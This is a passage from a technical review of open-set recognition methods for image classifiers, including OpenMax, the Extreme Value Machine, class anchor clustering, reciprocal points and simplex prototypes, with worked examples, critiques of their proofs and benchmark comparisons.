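For each class, OpenMax takes the 20 largest distances and fits a *Weibull distribution* to them. The probability that this distribution assigns to values up to $d$, its cumulative distribution function (CDF), is

$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

for $d$ above the shift $\tau_j$, and zero below it. The scale $\lambda_j$ and the shape $\kappa_j$ control how quickly the curve rises. OpenMax treats $F_j(d)$ as the probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $j$. With a shift of 8, a scale of 4 and a shape of 2, that probability is 0.22 at a distance of 10, 0.63 at 12 and 0.98 at 16.

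The fit uses only the largest distances because typical ones give little information about where a class ends. Extreme-value theory also gives a reason to expect a particular curve at the edge. Under broad conditions, the average of many independent values tends toward a normal distribution. The Fisher–Tippett theorem is a similar result for the largest of those values. If its distribution converges after suitable rescaling, the limit must belong to one of three families. The reversed Weibull is the family that applies when the values have an upper limit. The ordinary Weibull is the corresponding form for the smallest values when there is a lower limit.

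The theorem motivates OpenMax's fit but does not prove it correct. It describes how the largest value in a sample is distributed across repeated samples, whereas OpenMax fits an ordinary Weibull to the 20 largest values in one sample.

The number 20 came from tuning. In a supplement to the 2015 preprint, Bendale and Boult report that fitting more distances made OpenMax reject more unknown and fooling images, but also more images of known classes, so the F-measure fell. Bisgin and colleagues later tuned a version of OpenMax on nine combinations of network and test, and the best number ranged from 250 to 1,000. ImageNet has only about 1,000 to 1,300 training images per class, so the upper settings fit a Weibull curve to most of a class's distances, and extreme-value theory gives no reason to expect that many of them to follow one.

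### Moving part of the score to "unknown"

When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them, which was ten in the experiments. It multiplies the logit $v_i$ of the class with rank $i$ by

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the input to that class's mean. The fraction makes the largest change to the top-ranked class, because nobody expects a dog to lie close to the mean of the tenth-ranked class. The logit for "unknown" is the total amount removed:

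$$\hat{v}_0 = \sum_i v_i\,(1 - \omega_i)$$

Softmax then turns the revised logits and the new one into probabilities.

The raccoon from the first example had logits of 4 for dog, 1 for frog and 0 for bird. Suppose $\alpha$ is 3 and the raccoon has an outlier probability of 0.9 for both dog and frog. The dog logit falls to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and the frog logit to 0.7, while "unknown" receives a logit of 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7. The probability of dog drops from 0.94 to 0.22, and "unknown" becomes the most probable output at 0.65.

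OpenMax rejects an input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. The threshold is meant to catch unknown classes that resemble known ones. A shark of an unfamiliar species may produce roughly the same pattern of logits as a known shark, only weaker, so its distance from the known class's mean may be too small to trigger rejection. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ and the number of distances by testing different values on training images and a sample of images from unknown classes, so the method still needs some examples of what to reject.

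The preprint and the conference paper both have $\exp[-(\ldots)]$ where the formula for $\omega_i$ above has $F_i$, although the accompanying text calls the quantity a Weibull CDF. The printed version is almost certainly a misprint, because it would reduce the logit most for an input exactly at the class mean and not at all for one very far away. The released code multiplies each logit by one minus the product of the Weibull score and a rank factor, which matches the text. Sfeila (2024), in the documentation of *MeROS*, a Python package based on OpenMax, also treats a high CDF as a reason to lower the logit, and mentions "apparent inconsistencies/errors/typos" in the paper. Unlike the original, *MeROS* also penalises inputs unusually close to the mean.

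### The AlexNet experiment

Bendale and Boult used a publicly available copy of AlexNet that labels about 57.1% of the validation images from the 2012 ImageNet competition correctly. They tested it on 80,000 images:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes.
- 15,000 photographs from about 360 categories that were in the 2010 competition but not in the 2012 one.
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class.

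Their F-measure counts correct labels on known images as successes, and wrong labels on known images and accepted unknown or fooling images as errors. Correct rejections do not enter the formula.

OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, against 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same logits. The 1-vs-set machine is a weak baseline because it replaces AlexNet's own classifier with linear SVMs, so the gap may partly come from the SVMs classifying known classes less accurately.

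Softmax with its best threshold is a better baseline than the plain network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than thresholded softmax (4.3 percentage points) and 9,847 more than the plain network (12.3 points), so thresholding alone accounted for about two thirds of OpenMax's improvement over the plain network. If AlexNet had its usual accuracy on the known classes, the plain network was right on about 36% of all the test images, thresholded softmax on 44% and OpenMax on 48%.

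These totals combine photographs with fooling images, and OpenMax was much better at rejecting the fooling images. In one published example, it lowered the baseball probability of a fooling image from 1.0 to 0.00. But it raised the baseball probability from 0.15 to 0.17 for a photograph of rocks that AlexNet mistook for a baseball, and it raised the streetcar probability from 0.52 to 0.64 for a subway train, an unknown class. Bendale and Boult say such mistakes are inevitable when an unknown class closely resembles a known one. OpenMax also rejected an image of a mushroom that softmax had labelled correctly with a probability of 0.9991.

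The experiment is good evidence that OpenMax could reject the fooling images available at the time, but weaker evidence that it could reject unknown classes in ordinary photographs. It also covers only one network.

### A theorem that needs positive logits

Bendale and Boult also prove that a network with OpenMax is an open-set recognition function, because a threshold on the probability of "unknown" manages open-space risk in the space of activation vectors. They base a CAP model on the Weibull probabilities, which depend on distance from the class means. They then describe OpenMax as a weighted monotonic transformation of those probabilities and apply the two 2015 theorems on sums and linear transformations.

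The proof has two problems. The first is its claim that $1-\omega_i$ falls with distance, which is true of the misprinted formula but false of the corrected one. This is easy to repair, since $\omega_i$ itself falls with distance in the corrected version. The second, more serious problem is that the theorem on sums requires fixed weights between 0 and 1, whereas OpenMax multiplies the Weibull probabilities by logits, which vary from input to input, have no upper limit and can be negative.

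The following calculation, which is not in Bendale and Boult's paper, shows why that matters. Take three classes with $\alpha = 3$, and inputs so far from every class mean that all the Weibull probabilities are practically 1. OpenMax then multiplies the highest logit by 1/3 and the next by 2/3, and leaves the lowest unchanged:

| Original logits | Revised logits | Logit for "unknown" | Decision |
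|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 20 | reject |
| −30, −33, −36 | −10, −22, −36 | −31 | accept |
| 30, −33, −36 | 10, −22, −36 | 9 | accept if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.73 |

OpenMax correctly rejects the input with logits of 30, 0 and 0, but it accepts the one with logits of −30, −33 and −36. Multiplying a negative logit by a fraction raises it, so the adjustment meant to penalize the top class increases its score, and that class ends up with a probability above 0.9999. The last row shows that a positive top logit is not enough to prevent a wrong acceptance, since negative logits in lower-ranked classes can pull the score for "unknown" below that of the top class.

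A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, because the network becomes more confident as the input moves further from the data. If the input moves out until the negative logits double to −60, −66 and −72, the revised top logit is 24 above its nearest rival instead of 12. The same happens in neighbouring directions, so the accepted region contains a cone that extends to infinity. By the 2013 definition, the region's open-space risk approaches 1 as the outer ball grows, so the theorem is false as stated.

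It does hold if the $\alpha$ highest logits are positive and $\alpha$ is 10, as in the experiments. If the Weibull probability is at least 0.56 for each of these ten classes, OpenMax moves at least 0.9 × 0.56, or just over half, of the top logit to "unknown", which then exceeds what remains of the top logit. The two highest classes together contribute at least 0.95 times the second logit to "unknown", while at most 0.55 of the second logit remains. With the third class's contribution, "unknown" exceeds the whole third logit and so every logit below it. "Unknown" then has the highest probability and OpenMax rejects the input. An accepted input must therefore have a Weibull probability below 0.56 for at least one of these classes, which puts it within a finite distance of that class's mean.

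Ordinary training does not guarantee positive logits, because softmax depends only on their differences. Suppose we subtract 36 from every logit of a trained network by changing the biases in its last layer. The class means shift by the same amount as the inputs' logit vectors, so the Euclidean distances and the Weibull fits stay the same. But an input with logits 30, 0 and 0, which OpenMax rejected before, now has logits −6, −36 and −36. OpenMax revises these to −2, −24 and −36, with −16 for "unknown", and accepts the input because −2 is the largest.

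Subtracting each input's lowest logit before the reweighting might fix the problem. The logits −30, −33 and −36 would become 6, 3 and 0. OpenMax would then revise these to 2, 2 and 0, assign 5 to "unknown", and reject the input. The subtraction would also change the scores of ordinary photographs, so its effect on accuracy would need testing. The conference paper repeats the preprint's theorem and proof without any condition on the logits.

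The counterexample may have little bearing on how AlexNet handles real photographs. OpenMax rejected fooling images well with AlexNet, which suggests their highest logits were usually positive. But a proof of bounded risk has to cover the whole space, including the parts that no test image reached.

The bound also depends on the measure of distance. Bendale and Boult combine Euclidean distance with *cosine distance*, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. They warn in the supplement that cosine distance alone is not compact abating, because a point can be very far from the class mean and still lie in the same direction. Bisgin and colleagues use cosine distance alone, measured between the feature vectors that enter the last layer instead of between the logits. Their version may reject unknown classes well, but the 2016 theorem does not apply to it even when the logits are positive.

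### One model for each training example

The *Extreme Value Machine* (EVM) does not use logits in its scores. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, build a separate model around each training example in feature space. For a given dog, they find the closest training examples from other classes and halve those distances. Half the distance to a frog is roughly where a boundary between the two would lie if that frog were the dog's nearest neighbour from another class. They then fit a Weibull distribution to the smallest half-distances and define the probability that a new point $x'$ belongs with the dog $x_i$ as

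$$\Psi_i(x') = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i - x' \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right]$$

The exponential is correct here because the formula gives the probability of inclusion, not the probability of being an outlier. Extreme-value theory also applies more naturally than in OpenMax. Half-distances cannot fall below zero, so the smallest of many half-distances should approach a Weibull distribution, provided there are enough examples from other classes and a limiting distribution exists.

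The score of a class is the highest $\Psi_i$ among its examples. If no class's score reaches a threshold $\delta$, the EVM rejects the input. The 2015 paper recommends choosing $\delta$ by cross-class validation, while *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) says that the published version of the EVM uses a heuristic formula.

The bound follows directly from the formula. A training example accepts a point only within a radius of

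$$\lambda_i\,(-\ln \delta)^{1/\kappa_i}$$

so for any positive $\delta$ the accepted region of a class is a finite collection of balls. With a scale of 6, a shape of 4 and a threshold of 0.1, the radius is 7.4. Nothing multiplies the score by a logit, so the failure of OpenMax cannot occur here.

The balls can still be too large because their size depends on how far away the other known classes are, not on how tightly the dogs cluster. If every frog and bird were ten times as far from the dogs, the radii would be ten times as large, and a raccoon in the empty space between the classes could count as a dog. OpenMax is less prone to this problem because it fits distances within a class.

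Keeping a model for every example takes a lot of memory, so Rudd and colleagues drop an example when the model of another example from the same class already gives it a high probability. They call the remaining examples *extreme vectors*. Fitting also takes a lot of computation. Bisgin and colleagues point out that it compares each example with all those from other classes, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

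Rudd and colleagues wanted a better method than Nearest Non-Outlier for learning new classes over time. They criticise Nearest Non-Outlier for ignoring how the training data are distributed, and use it as a baseline for their EVM on an ImageNet benchmark. They describe the EVM as accurate and efficient compared with other classifiers on the same deep features.

In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues tested the EVM on photographs of faces. The system had to recognise 602 people and reject two groups of strangers: 1,070 known unknowns, who were available in training, and 4,096 people who appeared only in the test. Thresholding the cosine similarity between feature vectors worked well when every face belonged to a known person, but poorly when strangers appeared. A linear projection trained with the known unknowns as an extra class rejected them very well, but not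 the strangers who appeared only in the test. The EVM handled both groups about equally well.

The experiment comes from the laboratory that developed the EVM, and Rudd and Boult are among its authors. The experiment used cosine distance, so each ball becomes a cone of directions with no outer limit unless all feature vectors have the same length. The advantage over a plain similarity threshold therefore supports fitting a separate scale around each example, but is not evidence that bounding the accepted region in Euclidean space improves rejection.

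## The case for training prototypes and rejecting by distance

OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine measure distances in networks trained only to tell the known classes apart. The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. This loss is small whenever the correct logit is well above the others, so very different lists of logits can give the same loss. In *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy cannot guarantee that images of one class end up close together.

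They illustrate this with a network trained to classify trains, buses and bicycles, whose three logits are easy to plot. The three classes formed large, crowded clusters that were hard to distinguish from the unknown classes, bears and possums. *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern with handwritten digits. In the features of an ordinary network, images of the same digit could lie farther apart than images of different digits.

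Prototype methods give each known class a prototype and train the whole network to place images of that class near it. If dogs reliably land close to the dog prototype, a large distance is a reason to reject an image. Rejection also depends on images from unknown classes, such as raccoons, landing farther away. Training encourages dogs to land near their prototype but includes no raccoons, so where raccoons land has to be tested.

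### Learned prototypes

In convolutional prototype learning, the method of Yang and colleagues, the prototypes are points in feature space that the network learns along with its other weights. Each class $i$ has $K$ prototypes $m_{i1}, \dots, m_{iK}$, and an input gets the class of the nearest one. For training, the distances from the feature vector $f(x)$ become probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{-\gamma \lVert f(x) - m_{yj} \rVert^2}}{\sum_k \sum_l e^{-\gamma \lVert f(x) - m_{kl} \rVert^2}}$$

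The constant $\gamma$ controls how sharply probability falls with distance. The loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which Yang and colleagues call *distance-based cross-entropy*.

This loss alone does not solve the problem. With one prototype per class, the term $\lVert f(x) \rVert^2$ appears in every squared distance and cancels, so the boundary between two classes is a flat plane, as in an ordinary network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such a network still divides up the whole feature space and cannot reject unknown classes. They therefore add a compactness term, the *prototype loss*:

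$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \lVert f(x) - m_{yj} \rVert^2$$

Here $m_{yj}$ is the nearest prototype of the correct class, and $\lambda$ weights the term. The term leaves the boundaries flat but pulls the training images closer to their prototypes. Yang and colleagues call the combination generalised convolutional prototype learning (GCPL).

Suppose the dog prototype is at (0, 0), the frog prototype is at (4, 0), and a raccoon's feature vector is (−1, 3). With $\gamma = 0.1$, the calculation is:

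| | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to prototype | 3.16 | 5.83 |
| Squared distance | 10 | 34 |
| $e^{-0.1 \times \text{squared distance}}$ | 0.368 | 0.033 |
| Probability | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A system that accepts any probability above 0.9 labels the raccoon a dog, while one that accepts only inputs within a distance of 2 from a prototype rejects it. Moving the raccoon farther from both prototypes can raise the probability that the classifier assigns to dog, as with the nearest class mean classifier. Yang and colleagues say that either probability or distance can be used for rejection, but the argument for compact clusters applies only to distance.

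The same researchers (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later adapted the method to open-set recognition in *Convolutional Prototype Network for Open Set Recognition*, and presented the new version as a way to make convolutional networks more robust to unknown classes.

In *P-ODN*, Shu, Shi and colleagues (2019) object that Yang and colleagues' 2018 method needs many labelled examples of the unknown classes. The objection applies to learning a new class, where the method averages the features of the class's examples to get a prototype, but not to rejection by distance. Shu and colleagues' own method, tested on videos of human actions, learns a prototype and a radius for each class. It also computes separate thresholds for each class from the training examples that the network classifies correctly.

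### Fixed anchors

Learning prototypes and features together can be unstable, because each depends on the other. Miller and colleagues fix the prototypes in advance and call them *anchors*. They put each class's anchor 10 units along that class's own axis in logit space. With three classes, the anchors are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), so every pair is equally far apart.

Their class anchor clustering (CAC) loss has two terms. If $d_j$ is the distance from an image's logits to the anchor of class $j$, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

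$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda d_y$$

The logarithm is the *tuplet* term, which is cross-entropy applied to the negative distances. It is small when the correct anchor is much closer than the others. The *anchor* term $\lambda d_y$ penalises the distance to the correct anchor itself, with $\lambda = 0.1$ in the experiments.

A dog that lies 1 unit from the dog anchor and 5 from the frog anchor has a tuplet term of 0.018. A dog at distances of 10 and 14 has the same tuplet term, because the difference is again 4. The anchor term differs, adding 0.1 to the loss of the nearby dog and 1.0 to that of the distant one.

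After training, Miller and colleagues move each centre to the average position of the training images that the network classified correctly. They then compute a rejection score for each class:

$$r_i = d_i\left(1 - \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}\right)$$

The system rejects an input if its smallest score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise picks the class with that score. For the raccoon at (−1, 3), the score is 0.21 for dog and 5.45 for frog.

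Miller and colleagues say that this rule minimises open-space risk because inputs farther from the centres are more likely to be rejected. This claim motivates the method, but they do not prove it, and a calculation with the same two prototypes shows that the score does not always increase with distance. The point (2, 0), halfway between dog and frog, is 2 units from each and gets a score of 1.0. The point (−10, 0) is 10 units from the dog prototype, but its score is only 0.18 because the frog prototype is 4 units farther away. A threshold of 0.5 therefore rejects the nearer point and accepts the more distant one. Such distant points may be rare in a trained network.

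### Points that represent what a class is not

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, argue that forming compact clusters solves only part of the problem, because the loss contains no information about the space where unknown classes might fall. They give each class one or more *reciprocal points*, which represent everything outside the class. A dog should lie farther from the dog class's reciprocal points than frogs, birds and raccoons do.

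The probability of a class therefore increases with distance. If $D_k(x)$ is the average squared distance from the features of $x$ to the reciprocal points of class $k$, then

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\gamma D_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{\gamma D_i(x)}}$$

Suppose a dog photograph has squared distances of 6 from the dog class's reciprocal point and 2 from the frog class's. With $\gamma = 1$, its probability of being a dog is 0.98. A raccoon photograph with distances of 3 and 2 has a 0.73 probability of being a dog. The method rejects an image if its largest $D_k(x)$ is below a threshold, so a threshold of 5 accepts the dog and rejects the raccoon.

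Training with this probability alone had little benefit. In a test on handwritten digits, the reciprocal points ended up near the origin, and images of clothing, the unknown classes, overlapped heavily with the digits. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term for open-space risk. With one reciprocal point per class, it is

$$\lambda\,(D_k(x) - R_k)^2$$

where $k$ is the correct class and $R_k$ is a learned margin. The term keeps the images of a class at roughly the same distance from its reciprocal point. The classes then spread around the edge of a limited region, and Chen and colleagues expect unknown inputs to fall inside it. With this term, the largest distances ranged from about 1 to 6 for the clothing and from about 5 to 8 for the digits.

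Chen and colleagues expect unknowns in the middle because a network has no evidence for assigning them to any one class. They also cite Dhamija and colleagues, who observed earlier that unknown inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors. Both reasons are plausible, but neither proves that open-space risk is low. Chen and colleagues' condition requires every unknown input to lie within $R_k$ of the reciprocal points, but they compute the loss only on known images. The rule also accepts any feature vector that lies far enough from a reciprocal point, so the accepted region has no outer limit.

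*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) extends the reciprocal-point method with a distance that accounts for direction and a more flexible margin constraint. It also trains a generator to produce confusing images that look like known classes to a discriminator network but have features close to all the reciprocal points. Chen and colleagues define open-space risk as a ratio of volumes, much as Scheirer and colleagues did, and present a theorem to support the margin constraint.

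Another objection is that learned prototypes can settle in parts of the feature space where unknown classes fall. *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* (2021) raises a similar concern and constrains where the prototypes lie, because compactness alone still leaves some open-space risk.

The reciprocal-point methods have drawn the same criticism. In *Adversarial Motorial Prototype Framework for Open Set Recognition*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that some unknown inputs tended to spread towards the known classes under the adversarial version of these methods. Both 2021 papers on adversarial methods rely partly on plots of features from a small network trained on handwritten digits, and each paper's plots show its own new method giving the cleanest separation. These plots help explain an idea, but they are weak evidence of how well the methods work on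 photographs.

### What the early benchmarks showed

The following AUROCs come from the CIFAR, TinyImageNet and digit splits described earlier. CAC and the reciprocal-point method used only known classes in training. The first four rows are for the small network from Neal and colleagues' benchmark, and the last is for a larger network, a Wide-ResNet.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
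|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| OpenMax | 0.981 | 0.894 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.576 |
| CAC | 0.991 | 0.941 | 0.801 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.760 |
| Reciprocal points | 0.989 | 0.934 | 0.827 | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.688 |
| Reciprocal points, Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.809 |

These were large improvements at the time. OpenMax had barely beaten a softmax threshold on CIFAR-10 and had not beaten it on TinyImageNet. Miller and colleagues also report that CAC matched the closed-set accuracy of ordinary training.

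The comparison with softmax is less secure than it looks. The softmax figure for CIFAR-10 is the one Neal and colleagues published in 2018, and Chen and colleagues say they took all their baseline figures from an earlier paper. They also report no softmax result for the Wide-ResNet, so their table doesn't show how much of the best result is due to the loss. Changing the network raised the AUROC of reciprocal points on TinyImageNet by 0.121, slightly more than the 0.111 gap between reciprocal points and softmax on the small network.

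Published results for the same baseline could also vary widely. For C2AE, a method that rejects images it cannot reconstruct well, Chen and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.895 on CIFAR-10, while Miller and colleagues list 0.711. C2AE beats every method on the small network if the higher figure is used, but is well behind CAC if the lower one is.

A fairer comparison uses the same network for every method. Chen and colleagues did this on Air-300, their dataset of 320,000 aircraft photographs, with 180 aircraft types as known classes and 120 as unknown. The AUROC was 0.771 for softmax, 0.791 for GCPL and 0.831 for reciprocal points. Without the open-space term, which limits distance, reciprocal points reached only 0.646, so their advantage on this dataset depended on that term.

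The term made almost no difference on a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few images. The AUROC was 0.551 with the term and 0.550 without it, compared with 0.545 for GCPL and 0.533 for softmax. All four results are only slightly better than chance.

To test more directly whether their loss, CAC, makes distance more informative, Miller and colleagues measured how much known and unknown images overlap in their distances to the nearest centre, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). CAC reduced the overlap on every dataset compared with cross-entropy, from 0.414 to 0.324 on MNIST and from 0.984 to 0.913 on TinyImageNet. This supports training with distances, but the TinyImageNet photographs were still far from the ideal of tight clusters with unknown classes well outside them.

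At low false positive rates, training on known unknowns could still be more useful than forming tight clusters. Miller and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and part of CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones. When the system accepted 10% of the unknown images, CAC correctly classified and accepted 73.8% of the known ones, against 66.5% for a method by Dhamija and colleagues that trains on known unknowns. When it accepted only 1% of the unknown images, CAC's rate was 32.5% and the other method's was 43.3%. The known unknowns also came from CIFAR-100, which may have helped the method that trained on them.

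Fixing the anchors had only a small advantage. Compared with learned centres, fixed anchors raised CAC's AUROC from 0.791 to 0.803 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.764 to 0.772 on TinyImageNet, but learned centres did slightly better on SVHN. The TinyImageNet gain is also smaller than the 0.012 difference between CAC's results on that dataset in the main comparison and in this one. A test with increasing numbers of TinyImageNet classes gives better evidence for fixed anchors, because performance fell faster with learned centres. Training with fixed anchors also took about half as many passes through the data.

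### Can one point stand for a varied class?

Dogs vary so much in appearance that a single prototype may be too simple to represent them. Suppose portraits of dogs have features near 0 on a line, and photographs of running dogs have features near 6. A prototype at 3 needs a radius of more than 3 to accept both groups, so it also accepts a raccoon with features at 3. Two prototypes, at 0 and 6, can accept both groups with a radius of 1 and reject the raccoon.

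Yang and colleagues handle this kind of variation by allowing several prototypes per class. Their compactness term pulls an image only towards the nearest prototype of its class, so the class can form separate clusters. In probabilistic terms, they model each class as a mixture of Gaussians with the prototypes as means.

However, the example assumes that the features are fixed. A deep network can learn to map portraits and running dogs to the same place in feature space, and training with a single prototype encourages this. Xia and colleagues use one prototype per class because they think that several would make the clusters looser and increase open-space risk. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe two further concerns from the literature, that low-quality images can produce unwanted prototypes and that prototypes of the same class can duplicate each other.

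Xia and colleagues also add a learned radius $R$ and penalise an image only if its scaled squared distance from the prototype exceeds $R$. The radius starts at zero and grows during training until the penalty disappears. Part of the fall in the penalty can therefore come from a larger radius instead of a tighter cluster. In the adversarial version of their method, generated images can shrink the radius again.

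There is little direct evidence on how many prototypes per class work best. Chen and colleagues varied the number of reciprocal points per class on Air-300 and found fairly stable performance, with a slight improvement at eight. This suggests that the number is not critical for their method, but the result may not carry over to prototypes because reciprocal points represent the outside of a class.

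A deeper problem is that compactness can remove the features needed to reject unknown classes. A network might need only fur and ears to tell dogs from frogs. A loss that pulls all dogs to one point rewards the network for discarding all other features that vary among dogs, including facial markings, which may be what distinguishes a raccoon from a dog. If the network discards them, the raccoon lands near the dog prototype, and no distance threshold can separate the two.

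On CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, CAC did worse than a method that also learns to reconstruct images and to recognise transformations of them, scoring 0.877 against 0.928 on CIFAR+10. Miller and colleagues suggest that, with only four known classes, CAC had too little data to learn features rich enough to separate unknown classes from known ones. They also concede that placing all anchors equally far apart may prevent the network from learning meaningful relations between classes.

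There is also evidence that more compactness can help. When Chen and colleagues added prototypes and a compactness term to their reciprocal points, AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.861 on CIFAR-10 and also improved on the five other benchmarks. The objection to compactness is probably strongest when the known classes are few and easy to tell apart, since the network then needs very little information to classify them.

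### What the geometry can prove

The methods above came with arguments about open-space risk but few guarantees. *Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) supplies proofs for a family of methods that fix the prototypes at the corners of a *regular simplex*, which are all equally far apart. The corners form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.

The choice of shape comes from *neural collapse*, a pattern seen late in the training of ordinary classifiers. The features of each class collapse towards their mean, and the class means approach the corners of a regular simplex. This weakens the original complaint about cross-entropy, since ordinary training can produce tight clusters too. Cross-entropy still does not guarantee them, however, and rejection depends on where the features of new images fall relative to the prototypes.

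Sharma and Mourya study a score that divides the distance to the nearest prototype by the average distance to the others:

$$U(z) = \frac{d_{\min}(z)}{\mu(z)}$$

The system accepts a feature vector $z$ if $U(z)$ is at most $\theta$, a threshold between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the raccoon at (−1, 3) has a score of 3.16/5.83, or 0.54, so the system rejects it if $\theta$ is 0.5. It also rejects the point (−10, 0), which was accepted under the CAC score but here has a score of 10/14, or 0.71.

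The accepted region is always bounded, and the proof needs only that the prototypes are distinct. Let $A_j$ be the average distance from prototype $j$ to the others. If $z$ lies at a distance $d$ from its nearest prototype $j$, the triangle inequality says that its average distance to the others is at most $d + A_j$. Its score is therefore at least $d/(d + A_j)$, and the system can accept it only if

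$$d \le \frac{\theta A_j}{1 - \theta}$$

With two prototypes 4 units apart, a threshold of 0.5 limits accepted points to within 4 units of a prototype. A threshold of 0.9 accepts points up to 36 units away, which is still a finite limit but hardly restrictive.

A regular simplex with $C$ classes needs at least $C - 1$ dimensions. For smaller spaces, Sharma and Mourya use prototypes that have equal length and sum to zero, such as the corners of a regular polygon. With these prototypes, a variant of the score based on squared distances accepts exactly one ball per class, though the balls may overlap. The region accepted by $U$ contains one such set of balls and lies inside another, so it is still bounded, although the prototypes are no longer all the same distance from one another.

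### A bound on false acceptance

Sharma and Mourya also bound the chance of accepting an unknown input, which open-space risk does not measure. They first rescale every unknown feature vector to the length of the prototypes, so that only its direction matters. (In the original feature space, this turns the accepted balls into cones without an outer limit.) If the directions of unknown inputs are close to uniformly spread in $d$ dimensions, the false positive rate is at most

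$$C e^{-(d-1)t^2/2} + C\delta, \qquad t = \frac{1 - \theta^2}{1 + \theta^2/(C-1)}$$

The number $\delta$ measures the largest departure from uniform directions. The bound works because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is unlikely to lie close to any of a few prototypes. With 8 classes, a threshold of 0.5 and perfectly uniform directions, 27 dimensions are enough to keep the FPR below 1%. A second version of the bound avoids the rescaling but still assumes uniform directions.

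Simulated unknowns with uniformly distributed directions behaved as predicted. With four classes and a threshold of 0.2, the system accepted 10.5% of them in three dimensions, 0.9% in five and none of 5,000 in eight. The bound on the acceptance rate was very loose, at 66% in five dimensions and 17% in eight.

Real unknown classes are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A network trained on dogs will probably map a raccoon roughly in the direction of the dogs, because it has learned to respond to fur and ears. Sharma and Mourya acknowledge that learned features can align with the prototypes, in which case $\delta$ may be large. Adding dimensions does not reduce the term $C\delta$, so with 8 classes and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the bound cannot fall below 40%.

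Measuring $\delta$ is also difficult. In a simulation with 1,500 perfectly uniform unknowns, the estimate was 0.044 when the true value was zero. Estimating $\delta$ also requires a sample of unknown inputs, and future unknowns may differ from that sample. The bound explains why high-dimensional prototype methods could reject well, but it cannot guarantee a low FPR for a real system.

Their threshold corollary concerns known inputs. To reject at most a share $\varepsilon$ of them, it sets

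$$\theta = \max_y \left( m_y + \tau_y \sqrt{2 \ln(1/\varepsilon)} \right)$$

or 1 if that is smaller. Here $m_y$ is the mean score of class $y$, and $\tau_y$ describes how quickly high scores become rare. Scores between 0 and 1 always satisfy the assumption with $\tau_y = 0.5$, but for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that gives a threshold of 1, which accepts everything. A useful threshold needs a smaller $\tau_y$ estimated from validation images, and Sharma and Mourya warn that the estimate can be too low. In their illustration with 30 examples per class, the estimated threshold was 0.092, but a correction for the small sample raised it to 1.

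### The 2026 experiments

To see how the geometry performs in practice, Sharma and Mourya trained the same architecture, a ResNet-18 with eight-dimensional features, with cross-entropy and with three kinds of prototypes: simplex corners, balanced fixed points and learned points. They then applied up to eleven rejection scores to each trained network. Besides CIFAR images, the tests covered blood cells (BloodMNIST) and colon tissue (PathMNIST). These are the AUROCs, averaged over five splits:

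| Benchmark | Cross-entropy, best score | Prototypes, best score | Learned prototypes, score $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 unknown | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| PathMNIST | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Cross-entropy did better than prototypes on four of the five benchmarks. Prototypes were ahead by 0.004 on BloodMNIST, which means little because results varied by about 0.1 between splits. On the three CIFAR benchmarks, the best scoring method for the cross-entropy network was ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image before computing a softmax probability.

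$U$, the score with the guarantees, was often the weak part of the prototype systems. On CIFAR+10, the network with learned prototypes reached 0.83 when scored by distance to the nearest training images, but only 0.64 with $U$. The features therefore contained information about novelty that the ratio of prototype distances did not capture. Prototype training also improved the nearest-neighbour result slightly, from 0.81 for the cross-entropy network.

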